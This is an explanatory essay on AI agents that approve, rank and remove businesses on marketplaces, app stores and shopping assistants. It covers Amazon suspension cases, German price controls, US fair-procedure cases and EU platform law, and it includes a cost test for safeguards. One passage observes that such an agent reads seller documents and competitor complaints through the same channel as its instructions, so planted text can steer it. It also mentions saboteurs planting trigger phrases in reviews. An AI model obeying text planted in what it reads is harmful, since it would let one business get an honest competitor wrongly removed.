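# AI Agents That Approve, Rank and Remove Other Businesses: Fair Procedure in Practice

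## What AI gatekeepers decide and whom they affect

A gatekeeping agent is an AI system that approves, ranks, suspends or removes businesses on someone else's behalf. Online marketplaces, app stores and search services use these agents to police or rank the sellers, developers and hotels that reach customers through them. Shoppers and purchasing departments have also begun to use AI assistants that search and compare for them, and these assistants determine which businesses their users hear about. The principal is the company or person the agent decides for, and the affected business is the seller, developer or supplier it decides about. Fair procedure here means the steps by which an affected business finds out about a decision and the reasons for it, and gets someone to reconsider it.

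In the summer of 2026, an independent merchant on Amazon's British marketplace went from normal trading to a deactivated account in under three weeks. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* retells the story the merchant posted on Amazon's seller forum. A few buyer accounts placed orders, asked for refunds and left one-star feedback, then complained that the goods were counterfeit. Amazon blocked the product listing, then restored it a few days after receiving the merchant's invoices. Three days later it suspended the whole account for the same stated reason. The merchant sent the invoices again and got an email clearing the listing for sale, but the account stayed shut.

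The merchant blames a competitor. An Amazon representative on the forum offered a different explanation. Invoices may prove that goods are genuine, but some brand owners also require written permission to sell them, and the account review may have depended on that permission. The thread ends without an outcome. Amazon has not disclosed how much of this was decided by software alone, and PPC Land infers automation from the pattern.

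### Admission, ranking and removal

Gatekeeping agents make three kinds of decisions, and the British merchant faced only one of them. The first is admission, in which the agent accepts or refuses a business, as when an app store approves or rejects a new app. The second is ranking, in which the agent puts the admitted businesses in order. It can demote a business by lowering its rank or taking away a prominent position, without removing it. The third is removal, which includes suspension, a temporary block on offers or an account, and delisting, which takes away an offer, a product or the entire business account.

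A temporary ban can last for months. In the Santa Monica Daily Press article *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), an owner describes an automated account ban that Meta took 155 days to reverse. A business may not survive that long. Bed Scrunchie, a bedding company with about $4.5 million in sales in 2024, lost its Amazon account just before that year's holidays. In *This entrepreneur says Amazon nearly destroyed his business* (2026), co-founder Jack Nekhala recalls that losing its biggest sales channel brought down practically the whole business.

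Demotion can put a seller out of business just as removal can, because a business with rent and wages to pay fails well before its orders reach zero. A seller's orders equal the number of shoppers, times the share who see the offer, times the share of those who buy. Removal cuts the share who see the offer to zero, and demotion reduces it. Suppose a shop needs 200 orders a month to break even, and 10,000 shoppers come looking each month. If half of them see its offer and 5% of those buy, it gets 250 orders. If a demotion cuts the share who see the offer to 10%, it gets 50, too few to stay in business.

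Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), examined the software Amazon uses to check other sellers' prices on amazon.de, which accounts for around 60% of German online retail sales. The software calculates a changing price cap for each offer. An offer that it classes as a pricing error disappears from the marketplace. An offer with a "significantly high" or "uncompetitive" price stays, but it loses the Buy Box (the highlighted offer on a product page), becomes less visible in search results and may lose access to advertising.

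The second treatment is formally a demotion. But the Buy Box generates the vast majority of sales on the site, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace*, and the list of other sellers beneath it generates only a small fraction. When the authority prohibited the practice in February 2026, it found that reduced visibility could cut turnover enough to push sellers out of the marketplace, and that sellers could not predict when it would happen, as Leaders League's *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator* reports. Amazon said that it would appeal. A company that offers safeguards against removal but not against demotion can avoid those safeguards by demoting a business instead of removing it.

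### How many businesses depend on a platform

The best recent figures on dependence on platforms come from Denmark. In late 2024 the Danish competition authority (Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen) surveyed 2,173 firms in industries where selling through platforms is fairly common, and published the results in *Danske virksomheders brug af online markedspladser* (2026). Of these firms, 24% sold through online marketplaces, which here include app stores and hotel booking sites. Among 506 firms that did, 63% considered it necessary, to a high or to some degree, to be on one specific platform, which is roughly 15% of all the firms surveyed.

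Dependence on platforms varies widely by industry. About three in four hotels found a specific platform necessary to a high degree, as did just under two thirds of media companies, which mostly sell through Apple's and Google's app stores. In retail and wholesale the share was a little under 30%, and a slightly larger share felt no such necessity, presumably because they have their own shops and websites. Marketplaces brought in 11% of sellers' revenue when the authority weighted firms by size, but 30% when it counted every firm equally, because small firms depend on them much more. For hotels, the size-weighted share was about half.

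These figures are based on firms' own judgements of necessity, and the choice of industries pushes them up, so they don't describe the Danish economy as a whole. Among the sellers, 66% saw marketplaces as an opportunity and only 2% as a threat, though two thirds of hotels chose "necessary evil". *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* (Calviño, 2026) summarises Eurostat data for 2024, in which 45% of EU firms with web sales used a marketplace and about 86% used their own site or app. Most firms that sell online therefore have another channel, but these data don't show whether they could survive on it.

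### Platform-side and buyer-side agents

All the cases so far involve a platform-side agent, which a marketplace, app store or search service runs to police or rank the businesses on it. Affected businesses have a different relationship with a buyer-side agent, which searches, compares or buys for a customer.

| Agent | Principal | Contract with the affected business | How the business learns of a decision |
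|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace or app-store agent (platform-side) | The platform company | Yes: the seller or developer terms | Usually a message after a refusal, suspension or delisting; a demotion may show only as falling sales |
| Shopping assistant (buyer-side) | The customer, although the assistant's provider controls how it works | Usually none before a purchase | Usually not at all |
| Company's purchasing agent (buyer-side) | The buying company | With existing suppliers; usually not with new ones | Only if the buyer tells suppliers that it has passed them over |

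Shopping assistants are the hard case because a shop that an assistant skips gets no visit, rejection or message, so it cannot tell a decision against it from a slow week. *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), Denmark's contribution to a meeting of rich countries' competition authorities, published by the OECD, observes that people who shop with an AI assistant often see only one result or a handful, and even they cannot see the ranking behind the selection. A shop ranked tenth on a web page still gets some customers, but it gets none from an assistant that names only three shops. The EU's existing transparency rules for rankings may not apply to these assistants.

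Who controls the assistant affects which shops it names. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) ask three questions about any intermediary: whether it represents one side or goes between both, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the two sides can do with each other. A lawyer, for example, represents one side. Kapoor and colleagues see today's big platforms as going between buyers and sellers in the platforms' own interest and setting the terms for both.

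Such a company would have the same incentives when it controls an AI agent. It earns money from its own products, advertisers and revenue-sharing deals, so it has reason to let the agent favour them. A user who leaves the searching to the agent no longer does the browsing that might have revealed a better offer. Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative called the "agent advocate", which the user controls and which has no obligations to a platform. It might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

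They use "platform agent" to mean any agent that a platform company controls in its own interest, including a shopping assistant that Amazon or Google offers to customers. Such an assistant acts for the buyer in a sale but also partly serves the platform's interests.

They take several objections seriously. Platform companies' agents may simply be more convenient, websites may block those agents before they do much harm, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent stays loyal to its user, and a start-up that builds advocates faces the same temptation to profit from them later. They answer that the two types are ends of a continuum and that moving some way along it is worthwhile. This is reasonable, but their case rests on incentives and on how platforms have behaved before. Experiments on how agents rank sellers are needed to measure how strong the effect is.

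The argument also concerns users much more than sellers. A shop gains if competitors can no longer pay for a better position. But an agent that is fully loyal to the buyer has no duty to the shop, and if it misreads the shop's returns policy, it will still drop the shop without telling it. The closest the proposal comes to a remedy is a set of clearinghouses, independent services through which agents' transactions would pass, with some means of recourse after misconduct. The proposal would also let users tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold certain credentials, which would subject small suppliers to another admission decision.

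American legal scholarship uses a broader concept, the consumer agent, meaning a private third party that actively works for a consumer in dealings with another business. Examples include a buyer's estate agent, a price-comparison plug-in and an AI shopper. On this account, the American statutes of the 1930s and 1940 supported brokers, investment advisers and unions, who act for investors and workers, while consumer law covered only dealings between a buyer and a seller. The proposed remedy is for the law to secure the consumer agent's access to the sites and data it needs and to hold it to a duty of loyalty, since people who hire an agent because they cannot judge a market will also have difficulty judging the agent.

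Many shopping tools also depend on commissions from sellers, which gives them a reason to pass over a shop that pays none. Incumbents have used lawsuits, terms of service and technical blocks against such tools, and Amazon has done so against AI shopping agents. The company behind a buyer-side agent can therefore become an affected business itself if a platform denies it access.

### What the principal delegates

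In all these arrangements, the principal sets a goal and delegates to the agent the job of applying it to cases the principal never sees. A marketplace decides to keep out counterfeits, for example, and the agent decides that a particular wholesaler's invoice does not prove that a seller's headphones are genuine. A shopper asks for a quiet dehumidifier under £150 and never learns about the forty that the agent passed over, or why. A company delegates a suspension decision when a fraud score triggers the suspension automatically, but not when an employee uses the score as a tool and makes up their own mind. A company that delegates the decision may still monitor the total number of suspensions, but that total doesn't show whether any particular one was right.

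How much judgement is delegated with the task depends on the technology. Rule-based filters, which apply a rule written in code, involve the least. Amazon's order defect rate works like one. It is the share of a seller's orders that led to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a card chargeback, and a seller above 1% risks losing the right to sell. With 150 orders, one bad order gives a rate of 0.67% and two give 1.33%, so two hostile buyers are enough to put a small seller over the limit. The rule is crude, but the seller can check the calculation and see exactly what went wrong.

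A trained classifier, further along the scale, takes in many features of a case and returns a score, and the company acts when the score passes a threshold. The classifier learns its rule from past cases that people labelled as violations or not. The company can measure how often the classifier errs on cases with known answers, but it can't point to a line of code when a seller asks which rule they broke. Real systems often combine methods from different points on the scale. Amazon's German price controls, for example, mixed algorithms, statistical models, rules of thumb and machine learning, according to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*.

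Language-model agents are at the far end, and they plan and act towards a goal with little human input. Such an agent can read a complaint, look up the supplier, ask for another document and close the account. Its rule is a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, so a lawyer or a seller can read it without knowing how to program. But they can no longer tell from reading it what will happen. "Remove any offer above the cap" has one meaning in code, whereas "Remove sellers whose prices look exploitative" leaves the model to interpret "exploitative" in each case, and its interpretation may vary.

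The effects of changing a rule also become harder to predict. A programmer who moves a threshold from 1% to 2% can list the sellers whose treatment will change, but someone who replaces "exploitative" with "unreasonable" in a prompt has to rerun old cases through the agent. Outcomes can also change while the prompt stays the same, because the provider has updated the model. Denmark's note to the OECD lists the layers of such a system (the underlying model, its training and fine-tuning, the system that coordinates its outputs, and the application on top) and adds that even the platform may not be able to see fully into any of them.

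Sebastian Joseph, who runs a firm that manages Amazon accounts for sellers, told followers on LinkedIn that saboteurs plant particular phrases in reviews because those phrases trigger automatic suppression of a listing. PPC Land points out that Amazon has not confirmed that such triggers exist. If they do, an AI agent could do better than a keyword filter, because an agent that reads the whole review history might notice that six vague complaints arrived together from new accounts. But the agent reads the seller's documents and the competitor's complaint through the same channel as its own instructions, so text in either one can be written to steer it.

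### Notice, explanation and appeal

A business affected by such a decision may get notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal. Notice is a message telling the business that a decision has been made about it, what the decision covers and when it takes effect. An explanation gives the facts and the rule that led to the decision. A written explanation addressed to the business is called a statement of reasons. An appeal is a request to reconsider the decision, made to someone with the power to reverse it.

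The British merchant had some of each: a message about the suspension, "counterfeit" as the reason, and a place to upload invoices. But the messages contradicted one another, and the stated reason didn't mention needing the brand owner's permission, which may have been the real obstacle. The Amazon representative who did reply could look into the seller's side of the dispute but said they had "almost zero ability" to help with the buyers' side.

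## Deciding how much procedure a business is owed

A corner shop that stops ordering from a biscuit supplier owes the supplier no notice, explanation or appeal. So a company that sets up a gatekeeping agent has to decide whether it owes the affected businesses any procedure, and how much for each kind of decision. Statutes now settle part of this for some platforms, especially in the EU, but American courts worked out much of the reasoning before online platforms existed, in disputes over stockbrokers, stationers and doctors.

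### Older cases on private exclusion

Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas. They traded bonds and shares that had no central marketplace, so dealers found prices by calling one another. A firm without direct telephone lines to the larger dealers was at a serious disadvantage. One of Silver's firms had lines to ten members of the New York Stock Exchange, and the Exchange's rules let it approve or forbid such connections. The Exchange gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958 and withdrew it in February 1959 without warning him. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, and each time the Exchange told him that it did not disclose its reasons. By his account, one firm soon stopped operating and the other carried on at a much smaller scale.

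In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for firms that the Exchange and its members had jointly cut off from a service they needed to compete. Antitrust law normally forbids such a group boycott outright. The Exchange argued that a 1934 statute made it responsible for policing its members' dealings. The Court accepted that the statute could excuse some boycotts, but not this one, because the Exchange had refused to tell Silver the charges or hear his answer. The Court did not consider whether the Exchange had good reasons for cutting off the service.

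The justices also explained how a hearing prevents mistakes. People who must state the grounds for an accusation are less likely to make one they can't support, and the accused can often supply a fact that undermines one-sided information. A later trial is a poor substitute because nobody can reconstruct what the Exchange would have decided if it had heard Silver first. Hearings also wouldn't be a great burden, since the Exchange already promised them to members accused of breaking its rules.

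*Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) describes an Amazon dispute that fits this reasoning. A small company lost the listing for its best-selling product, a sleep aid for puppies, after a rival alleged patent infringement. According to the company's lawsuit, one of the rival's patents dated from 1895 and was unenforceable, and the other covered an unrelated Japanese "combustion device". Asking the company for a reply might have revealed this within days. Instead, the company went to federal court and lost considerable sales in the meantime.

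*Silver* turned out to be a narrow precedent. In 1978 the members of Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, voted to expel Pacific Stationery without notice, explanation or a hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lack of procedure did not make the expulsion illegal, because antitrust law does not itself require any. The lack of a hearing had mattered in *Silver* only because the Exchange was relying on another statute to excuse a boycott. For the Court to condemn the expulsion outright, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing.

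Pacific also had much less at stake than Silver. It could still buy from the cooperative at the same initial price as members, and lost only the yearly rebate. In its last year of membership, the rebate was about $10,000, or roughly 0.13% of its total sales of about $7.6 million. A suspended marketplace seller may have lost far more and still have no claim under the provision that Silver used, because that provision covers agreements between firms and a marketplace that closes an account usually acts alone.

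California courts developed a broader rule, which the state's Supreme Court applied to a doctor in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000). Louis Potvin, an obstetrician with more than 35 years in practice, was one of 16,000 participants on the insurer MetLife's preferred provider lists. Either side could end his contract on 30 days' notice, with or without cause. MetLife ended it in 1992 and at first declined to say why. When Potvin pressed, it said he failed its malpractice history standard, which excluded doctors with more than two suits or $50,000 in payouts.

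Patients had sued Potvin four times, all before he signed the contract. The plaintiffs had abandoned three of the suits and settled the fourth for $713,000. MetLife did not respond to his request for a hearing. He said he had to report the removal to other insurers, which then dropped him too, and that he kept only a small fraction of his patients.

The court held, by four votes to three, that the contract's no-cause clause did not settle whether MetLife owed the doctor fair procedure. An insurer owes that duty if it is so powerful that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in a particular area. The trial court had to determine whether MetLife had that much power. Where the duty applies, the decision must be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", a phrase from an earlier case about an orthodontist rejected by professional associations.

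This rule measures power by how removal affects the business, which is a better guide than the size of the company that removes it. The case also shows the limits of a hearing. Rechecking the facts would not have helped Potvin, because MetLife's standard worked much like a rule-based filter and his settlement was fourteen times the limit. He could only have argued that three abandoned suits should not count, or that one settlement in a long career was a poor reason to drop him. He needed to make that argument to someone who could grant an exception or change the rule.

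The California cases protect people who already have a position more strongly than people who apply for one, because a member may have built a living around that position. Applicants still have some protection. The law firm Nelson Hardiman (2008) reported on a California appeal ruling that allowed medical providers to sue certain insurers for damages if the insurers refused them entry to a network without fair procedure. By contrast, Van Loo found in 2020 that online platforms had almost unlimited discretion under American law, except in copyright disputes, and that courts deferred to their internal rules.

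### A test for adding a safeguard

*Potvin* helps to decide who is owed procedure but gives much less guidance on how much. The most useful source on that question is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. Six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Eldridge*, it ruled six to two that the government didn't have to hold a hearing before stopping disability benefits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

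The Court weighed three factors. One was the private interest at stake. Another was the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of any additional safeguard. The last was the government's interest, including the administrative burden. These constitutional requirements bind governments and not private companies, but Van Loo argues that the same factors are a sensible way to judge a platform. The Court gave no formula, though the factors fit one:

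Add the safeguard if (e₀ − e₁) × L > C.

Here e₀ is the share of decisions that are wrong without the safeguard, e₁ is the share that are wrong with it, L is the loss from each wrong decision, and C is the cost of the safeguard per decision, including staff time and any harm to customers while a real rule-breaker stays in place. The test applies only to safeguards and doesn't set how sure an agent must be before it suspends anyone.

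Suppose a marketplace is deciding whether an employee should check each of its agent's decisions before it takes effect. The figures below are invented. In both columns, 5 decisions in 100 are wrong without the check and 2 are wrong with it. A wrong demotion costs the seller £40 before the next automatic price review corrects it, while a wrongly closed account costs £20,000 in lost profit and unsold stock. Checking an account closure takes longer than checking a demotion, and each of the 95 real rule-breakers does £200 of harm to buyers while the marketplace waits.

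| Per 100 decisions | Demoted offer | Closed account |
|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 3 | 3 |
| Loss per error | £40 | £20,000 |
| Total loss prevented | £120 | £60,000 |
| Staff cost | £1,200 (£12 each) | £6,000 (£60 each) |
| Harm to buyers from the delay | None assumed | £19,000 |
| Total cost | £1,200 | £25,000 |
| Add the check? | No | Yes |

Having a person check each demotion in advance costs ten times as much as it saves, but a cheaper safeguard may be worth its cost. Suppose the marketplace sends an automatic notice with every demotion, at 10p each, and an employee reviews only the cases where the seller objects. If four sellers in 100 object, the notices cost £10 and the reviews cost £48. If three of the four are right and a quick correction saves each of them £30, the benefit is £90 against a total cost of £58. The marketplace therefore owes the seller of a demoted offer a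 notice and a way to object, but not a human check in advance.

These answers depend on the size of the loss, and losing the Buy Box can cost a seller as much as losing its account. With the same error and cost figures, the check on account closures is worthwhile when a mistake costs the seller more than about £8,300 (£25,000 divided by three). A demotion that costs a seller that much should get a similar check.

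One faulty instruction can make an AI agent repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. If a badly worded prompt would wrongly demote 300 offers, and each demotion loses the seller £40, sellers would lose £12,000 in total. Spending £2,000 to test the prompt on old cases before using it would then be worthwhile, even though checking every demotion by hand is not. Similarly, if a shopping assistant misreads a shop's delivery terms for every customer, the shop may lose most of the sales it would have made through that assistant.

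The test also helps explain why a company might owe procedure it would not choose to provide. Suppose the marketplace loses only £1,500 in commission when it wrongly closes an account, because other sellers pick up most of the orders. Preventing three such errors would save it £4,500, less than the £6,000 it would spend on staff. A marketplace that counts only its own losses will therefore skip a check that would save its sellers £60,000.

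Error rates are the hardest numbers to find. Van Loo concedes that there is too little information about how well platforms decide disputes overall, and infers from individual stories, court cases and a few studies that they make too many mistakes. A company can estimate the error rate of its own decisions by giving a random sample to experienced reviewers, letting the sellers in the sample send evidence, and counting how many decisions the reviewers would change.

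### Proposals for platforms

Van Loo begins his case for legal rules with the scale on which platforms settle disputes. Amazon's largely automated system handled hundreds of millions of disputes a year, more than all the courts in the United States. Nearly three-quarters of its outside sellers had one to five employees. A former Amazon employee told Van Loo that the company assessed its reviewers on how many cases they completed, not on the quality or consistency of their decisions. American law already regulates how some other private companies settle disputes between their users, and his main example is disputed card charges.

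Through the 1960s, card companies often ignored customers who complained about a wrong charge. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gave cardholders the right to dispute a charge, for instance when the goods never arrived. Before rejecting a claim, the card company must investigate it reasonably within 90 days and explain its reasons. It cannot try to collect the disputed amount until it has done both, and it must show the cardholder its evidence on request.

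Merchants can respond to disputes too. One couple disputed the bill for their wedding cake, saying the colours were too bright. The baker sent photographs of the couple and their guests laughing and eating the cake, and was paid.

The comparison is good evidence that a private company can afford basic procedure for a huge number of small disputes. Card companies have automated much of the work and remained very profitable. It is weaker evidence about whether the decisions are right. Consumers win an estimated 80% to 90% of these disputes against merchants, who are in the position of marketplace sellers here. Van Loo notes that card companies have a legal incentive to side with consumers, since they can then avoid investigating.

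His example of credit bureaus, which compile people's borrowing records, is more discouraging. Since 1970, American law has required them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, yet one study found material errors in a quarter of consumers' files. Van Loo blames low penalties, among other things. He would let users sue platforms for breaches of procedure and have a regulator audit the platforms' records.

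His proposed rules for suspensions follow the logic of *Mathews*. The more essential a platform's service is, the more procedure a user should get before losing it. A platform could still suspend a dangerous product immediately. But if a merchant complains that a small competitor's reviews look suspiciously good, the platform should investigate and let the competitor explain before delisting anything. If removing a single product is enough, the platform should do that instead of closing the account. It should apply a higher standard to permanent bans and restore an account as soon as its owner wins an appeal. Users should be able to inspect the case against them, and important or difficult cases should eventually reach a human.

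Fischman-Afori's *Content Moderation by AI Systems* proposes a shorter list for AI systems that remove online speech. People affected by a decision should get reasons they can understand, an objective review by a human who is free to judge the individual case, and a chance to be heard and supply relevant information while the decision is still being made. Fischman-Afori calls this approach digital due process and contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which resembles product liability law and does not directly address individual rights. Sellers need such rights even when the system is accurate on average, because a low error rate does not help those whose cases are decided wrongly.

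The list was written to protect free speech and does not account for cost. If it required a human review of every demoted offer, it would fail the test above. But each element can be provided cheaply when little is at stake: a sentence naming the rule and the fact that triggered it, an online form for the reply, and a human review for those who ask. The reviewer's freedom to judge the case is harder to cut back, because an employee who could only confirm that Potvin's settlement exceeded $50,000 would have added nothing to MetLife's rule.

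### The case against procedural duties

Many people would object that a business should be free to choose its trading partners. A platform has paid to build its marketplace, and its reputation suffers when a seller cheats. Sellers agree to terms that let the platform end the relationship, and they can leave whenever they like. If the platform has to explain each removal, judges could end up second-guessing its commercial decisions, and it may keep bad sellers to avoid the trouble.

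This is persuasive when the excluded business has somewhere else to go, as Pacific Stationery did. It is much less persuasive for the many Danish hotels and media companies that considered one specific platform necessary. They are formally as free to leave as the platform is, but leaving would hurt them far more than it would hurt the platform. Van Loo adds that procedural rules leave most decisions about substance to the platform. That's mostly right, though a platform that must give a reason for its decision also needs to have one, so it loses the freedom to act arbitrarily.

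Economists might say that competition will solve the problem. A marketplace that removes good sellers loses their products and commission, and a rival can attract them by promising better treatment. There is some evidence that fair treatment helps a marketplace keep its users. eBay analysed why most buyers and sellers stayed after a dispute and found that it depended on whether the dispute had been resolved promptly, not on whether they had won.

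But sellers can only punish a platform for mistakes they can see. An appeals process is hard to judge before joining, and errors may stay hidden afterwards. A business that Google demotes in its search results gets no message. It has to search for itself to find out, and even then it cannot tell a penalty from an ordinary fall in the rankings. A seller that does discover a mistake on a marketplace would leave behind its reviews and many of its customers by switching. Competition for buyers may even make things worse, since buyers notice counterfeits but rarely notice that an honest shop is missing.

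The cost to small platforms is a more serious problem. A review team that costs £200,000 a year adds 20p to each decision on a platform that makes a million decisions a year, but £100 on one that makes 2,000. Rules designed for Amazon could therefore protect it from smaller competitors. When a lower court first ruled for Potvin, insurers similarly feared a flood of hearings and lawsuits, according to Psychiatric Times.

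Van Loo would set a size threshold so that the rules do not burden small or new platforms. The *Potvin* test of dependence seems better than size alone, because a specialist marketplace with twenty employees may be the only practical way to reach buyers in its trade. Such a marketplace removes few sellers, so it can meet a basic duty by emailing each one the reasons and having a manager read the reply. Most other small platforms would owe little, since their sellers can go elsewhere.

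The final objection is that procedure helps fraudsters. In his dissent in *Silver*, Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that a swindler who lost his telephone lines without a hearing could collect triple damages, even if the Exchange could prove the swindle beyond doubt. He also thought some cases might require swift action to protect public confidence. On a marketplace, advance notice gives a counterfeiter time to sell the remaining stock, and detailed reasons show what to hide next time. Reviewers can also be fooled. If two of the 95 rule-breakers in the example above persuade a reviewer to reinstate them and each cheats buyers out of £20,000, the cost of the check rises from £25,000 to £65,000, and the check is no longer worthwhile.

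Changing the order of events can solve much of this. *Mathews* allowed the government to stop payments before a full hearing, and a marketplace can likewise suspend a seller it suspects of serious fraud and hear the case promptly afterwards. Stewart's point about damages is a good reason to compensate only sellers who turn out to be innocent. The majority in *Silver* would answer that a later inquiry can't establish what a timely hearing would have changed. This matters less in a counterfeiting case, where an investigator can still examine the invoices and the goods.

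Skipping procedure also helps some fraudsters. Van Loo describes sellers who post fake glowing reviews on a competitor's page so that Amazon's automated checks will suspend the competitor. Some targets noticed the fake reviews and warned Amazon, but lost their accounts anyway.

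## Finding out which laws cover the agent

The cost test helps a company decide how much procedure it should offer. For many companies that sell access to EU customers, the law already sets a minimum. Four EU laws may apply, each with a different trigger. The P2B Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, mainly protects businesses that reach consumers through a platform they have a contract with. Whether the DSA applies depends on what a service does with information that other people supply. The DMA applies to a short list of very large services. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects only individuals, not companies.

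The first three laws apply in the same way whether an employee or an AI agent makes the decision. Only Article 22 depends on whether the decision is automated. The EU's AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and scoring people's credit but not approving or ranking sellers.

Five questions will place most gatekeeping agents:

1. Has the affected business agreed to terms with the service, and does it sell to consumers through it? If so, the P2B Regulation's rules for "online intermediation services" apply.
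2. Does the service search the open web? Then it is probably a search engine, which has some duties under the P2B Regulation and others under the DSA.
3. Does the service store material that the business supplies, such as a product listing or an app? Then the DSA's rules for hosting services apply, and further rules apply if it shows the material to the public.
4. Has the European Commission put the service on its DMA list?
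5. Is the affected business a person trading on their own account, and does the agent decide without real human involvement? Then Article 22 may apply.

The laws overlap, so all five questions are worth answering. If Amazon's software closes the account of a sole trader in France, the trader could answer yes to four of them. A business that answers no to all five can rely only on general law, such as contract and competition law.

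### What brings a service under each law

The P2B Regulation covers businesses based in the EU that offer goods or services to consumers there, wherever the platform is based. It applies to marketplaces, app stores and hotel booking sites, and ticking a box to accept a platform's standard terms counts as making a contract. A Texan firm that sells to Germans on amazon.de falls outside the Regulation because it has no base in the EU. So does the British merchant in the counterfeit dispute, although Britain kept a version of the Regulation when it left the EU.

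The Regulation also leaves out wholesale trade, because the buyers must be consumers. A marketplace where factories buy parts from other factories has no duties to its sellers under the Regulation, however much they depend on the site. The Regulation does not cover a shop's choice of suppliers either, because the shop is their customer and not an intermediary. Amazon is both a shop and an intermediary, so it has P2B duties towards a seller who lists headphones on its marketplace, but not towards a manufacturer whose headphones it buys for its own stock.

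The DSA imposes duties in layers. Every intermediary service must explain in its terms how it restricts what users supply. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must also give them a statement of reasons when it restricts something as illegal or contrary to its terms. An online platform, which is a hosting service that shows the information to the public, also needs a complaints procedure. Marketplaces have extra duties, such as checking who their traders are. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets is exempt from most of the platform and marketplace duties, but as a hosting service it must still give reasons.

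Under the DMA, a "gatekeeper" is a company that the Commission has designated because of its size and position. As a rule, it must have at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them. The services that matter most to sellers, developers and hotels include Amazon's marketplace, Apple's and Google's app stores, Booking.com and Google Search. The Commission can also remove services from the list, as it did with Facebook Marketplace in April 2025.

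The following examples assume that the affected businesses are based in the EU.

| Decision | P2B Regulation | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent suspends a marketplace seller | Yes | Yes, including the duties of marketplaces and very large platforms | Yes |
| A craft marketplace with 20 staff and €3 million in turnover removes a seller | Yes, except for the internal complaints system | Yes, but mostly the hosting duties | No |
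| ChatGPT recommends shops it found on the open web | Probably, but only the rules for search engines | Yes, as a search engine | Not on the April 2026 list |
| A start-up's agent compares six shops' websites without any contract with them | No | Probably not | No |
| A manufacturer's agent chooses who will supply its screws | No | No | No |

As the last row shows, little of this law covers company purchasing. A supplier that earns half its income from one manufacturer may depend on the manufacturer more than a typical seller depends on Amazon, and still have no right to an explanation under these three laws.

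### Sole traders and companies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

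The right belongs to people because the GDPR protects personal data, which is information about an identifiable human being. The law exists to protect individuals' fundamental rights, especially the right to data protection, and its preamble expressly excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details.

Suppose Maria sells candles as a sole trader and a marketplace's agent closes her account because too many buyers asked for refunds. Her refund rate is information about her, and losing her income is significant, so Article 22 should protect her. If she had traded through a company, the refund rate would be information about the company. The marketplace could then close the account by mistake, cost Maria the same income, and have no duty to the company under Article 22.

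The boundary is less clear when the agent judges a company by its owner. If it refuses Maria's company because her passport failed an identity check, it has processed data about her, and she can use the GDPR to see the data and have errors corrected. It is harder to say whether the refusal is a decision about Maria or about her company.

A marketplace would do better to offer human review to all its sellers than only to sole traders, because a business's legal form is a poor guide to how badly it needs a review. A single review process also avoids the risk of misclassifying Maria.

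The GDPR may change, because the Commission has proposed amending several digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### Shopping agents without a contract

An AI shopping agent can open a retailer's website, compare prices and place an order without any agreement between its provider and the retailer. Göhsl, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket in March 2026, explains why the provider then falls outside the P2B Regulation's definition of an online intermediation service. Göhsl reads the definition as requiring the platform to have one contract with the consumer and another with the business. The Regulation expressly requires only the contract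 with the business, but the provider lacks that contract, so it falls outside the definition on either reading.

The DMA takes this definition from the P2B Regulation, so it has the same gap. A company could meet the DMA's size thresholds and still run a shopping agent that does not count as an intermediation service.

Whether the P2B Regulation's rules for intermediation services apply depends on the provider's dealings with each shop, so the same assistant can be covered for some shops and not for others. Suppose 40 shops sign up to let an assistant take orders for them, and the assistant also searches the websites of 400 others. The 40 can probably rely on the Regulation, but the 400 cannot use its rules for intermediation services. This gives the provider a reason to avoid contracts, because if it signs up shops and treats them openly, it takes on legal duties that a competitor avoids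 by reading the same shops' websites without asking.

Göhsl wants the EU to rewrite the definitions so that they fit AI services. Shops have a strong case for this, since losing customers hurts them just as much when they have no contract. But many P2B duties make sense only within a continuing relationship. For example, a marketplace can write to a seller because the seller has an account. If a shopping assistant answers a million requests a day and passes over 40 offers each time, sending a notice for every rejection would take 40 million messages a day, nearly all of them about sales the shop had little chance of making.

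Extending every duty to shopping agents would therefore fail the cost test. Two cheaper duties that don't require a contract would probably pass it: publicly explaining how the agent chooses between shops, and providing an address where a shop can report that the agent has misread its prices or delivery terms.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

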